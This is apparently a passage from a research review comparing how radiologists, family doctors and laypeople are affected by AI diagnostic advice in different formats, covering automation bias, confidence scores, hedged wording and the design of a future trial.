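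| Advice | GPT-4's diagnosis correct | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in points (95% interval) | Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% first, 80% in list | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

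Only step-by-step reasoning clearly helped the radiologists in this experiment. They repeated the model's wrong first choice most often when it came with four alternatives, although critics of single answers worry about anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first information received. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an "illusion of completeness", so doctors stop looking for a sixth. Written reasoning may help them spot where the model went wrong.

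The last column probably overstates how much the lists misled the radiologists, because doctors and models can make the same mistake independently. In the primary care simulation in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), the software also produced diagnoses that some doctors never saw. When the software's diagnosis was wrong, 39 percent of those doctors' first diagnoses still matched it.

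GPT-4 also made the most errors when it wrote a list. Its first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, compared with five when it gave one diagnosis and four when it reasoned step by step. On the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, radiologists scored 96 percent with lists, 90 percent with one diagnosis and 94 percent with step-by-step reasoning. These gaps are too small to rank the formats, and this subset leaves out the cases where the format mattered most. A separate analysis of all the cases, adjusted for the model's errors, still favored step-by-step reasoning.

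Cusacovich and colleagues found a clearer benefit from lists, though they compared them with doctors who had no help and couldn't look anything up. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half, an assistant displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses and suggested questions to ask. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the correct one in 75 percent of assisted consultations and 62 percent of the others. Their first diagnosis was correct in 57 and 48 percent, a difference that could be chance. As in the AMIE experiment, the evidence is stronger for including the right diagnosis than for choosing it. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

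### Anchoring and automation bias

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms, each shown with one suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. A single answer can strongly anchor doctors, even though it did less damage than a list in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues.

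Doctors trained to be skeptical of AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice for three of the six patients. Those doctors' first-choice diagnoses were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the others. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of the participants chose to consult the advice. Because every doctor could see AI advice, the trial doesn't show how they would have done without it.

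Some doctors instead rely too little on AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists whose first diagnosis was wrong switched to the AI's correct one only 10 percent of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own diagnosis 86 percent of the time, but the AI barely improved their accuracy.

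Doctors' trust in an answer also depends on the sources shown with it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer exam-style questions, then showed them a model's answer with its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they had answered correctly and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have seen support because they already found the model's answer plausible.

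The effect of an AI's suggestion also depends on when people see it. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians and members of the public deferred more to a suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier work in which suggestions improved accuracy much more when they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis. Both findings make sense if undecided people are easier to sway, whether the suggestion is right or wrong. Asking doctors for their own diagnosis first is a reasonable precaution, and it didn't prevent large gains in the experiments with AMIE and with cited sources.

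### Confidence scores and cautious wording

In interviews for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Training a model to state its confidence addresses that complaint, but stated confidence can also mislead doctors. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes an online experiment on breast cancer decisions with 28 health professionals. High confidence scores increased their trust but led them to rely on the AI too much, which lowered their accuracy. When scores were low, they trusted the AI less, agreed with it less often and took longer to decide. A high score helps only if it reflects the model's actual accuracy, which calibration training tries to ensure.

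*DiagLink* (2026) describes a system that gave physicians three possible diagnoses for each of 12 test cases, along with the relative likelihood of each diagnosis. The physicians trusted the correct diagnoses more than the incorrect ones, and the researchers saw no noticeable anchoring.

Members of the public don't necessarily answer more accurately when they see a model's uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with a model's reply. Half the replies were right. One group saw only the replies. The other three each saw one addition: a single uncertainty score, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on the words with the highest uncertainty. All four groups got between 62 and 66 percent right, with no significant differences.

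The displays did change people's behavior. Shading individual words raised agreement with the model from 67 to 73 percent, although it was meant to show doubt. When each reasoning step had a score, people opened the model's links for 32 percent of questions instead of 56 percent and searched the web less. They seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The scores came from GPT-4o mini without calibration training, and models like it are often overconfident, so a well-calibrated model might help more.

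The effect of a verbal hedge depends on its wording. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about common symptoms, some worded confidently and some tentatively. For the ten medically accurate replies, ratings of how confident the chatbot sounded averaged 5.4 out of 7 with confident wording and 5.3 with tentative wording. For the five inaccurate replies, they averaged about 4 with either wording. Respondents seem to have judged confidence more by whether the advice was plausible than by words such as "probably".

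Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people would seek a second opinion. The share who would ranged from 50 to 89 percent for replies with a disclaimer and from 41 to 88 percent for those without. The replies also differed in other ways and everyone saw them in the same order, so the survey can't isolate the effect of a hedge or a disclaimer. Still, the results weaken the idea that adding "this is not medical advice" to every reply protects people.

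### Effects on trust, time and tests

In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed a model's outlines of diseased areas on spine scans, with and without a display of its uncertainty. The display raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut their review time from 45 to 39 seconds. The experiment didn't measure whether they made fewer mistakes, and physicians who review faster and trust the model more could miss more of the model's errors.

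Doctors' confidence can also rise without a change of mind. When radiology residents reread mammograms with AI, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, their confidence changed in 19 percent of readings, usually upward, and their classification changed in only 10 percent. The study didn't test rereading without AI, so a second look alone might have had the same effect. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, German doctors training in general practice also said that language models reduced their uncertainty, mostly by confirming what they already thought, and one described "a false sense of security".

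Lists took little or no extra time. Clinicians spent about seven minutes revising their lists whether they used AMIE or search, and the live assistant made consultations 11 percent longer.

The effect on which tests doctors order is harder to assess, although choosing tests is a main purpose of a differential diagnosis. The simulated consultations ended before the doctors could order scans or laboratory work, and the radiologists only had to name a diagnosis. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which some specialists received a chatbot's report before seeing the patient. Their notes did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment from those of specialists without the report. This is reassuring about automation bias in practice, but the report also didn't noticeably improve those decisions.

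A model trained with harm weights would list rare dangers more often, and doctors might order needless scans or learn to ignore the warnings. None of these experiments compared short lists with long ones or followed doctors long enough to see whether they stopped reading the lists.

### Lawyers and their clients

These experiments tested health professionals and members of the public with medical questions, so they provide little evidence about lawyers or judges. An employee asking about a non-compete has a different use for uncertainty, which is to learn what facts the answer depends on. "It depends" resembles the disclaimers that had no consistent effect, whereas "if you work in California, the clause is void" shows the employee which fact to supply. Some of Denecke and Gabarron's respondents wanted chatbots to ask follow-up questions and give clear next steps, which is weak evidence for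 such answers. A direct test would give people in different states a flat "yes", a vague hedge or a conditional answer, then check whether they reached the right conclusion for their own state. A test with lawyers would also have to record whether they checked the rule before relying on it.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared models that differed only in their training. Spitzer and colleagues changed the prompt, which affected both how the advice was presented and how accurate it was. To test the case against rewarding single correct answers, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on single answers and another on lists, then have clinicians use them on the same cases. Taveekitworachai and colleagues and Puri and colleagues have already trained such pairs, but they tested the models without clinicians.

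A third group of clinicians should use the model trained on single answers, with a prompt asking for a list, because such a prompt brought out many of the alternatives in the experiment by Puri and colleagues. Without this group, a benefit from seeing a list could be mistaken for a benefit from training the model on lists.

The test cases should include some where the list omits the correct diagnosis. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a 2021 trial in which the ten-item lists lacked the confirmed diagnosis for eight of 16 patients. Clinicians should write down their own diagnosis and then choose tests and treatment, so that researchers can count missed dangers and unnecessary scans as well as correct diagnoses.

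Such a trial would have to be large. In the radiology experiment, the group with one diagnosis and the group with five differed by 2.5 points, but with 24 radiologists in each group, the margin of error was about seven points. If radiologists varied as much in a new trial, each group would need about 180 of them to reduce the margin of error to 2.5 points.
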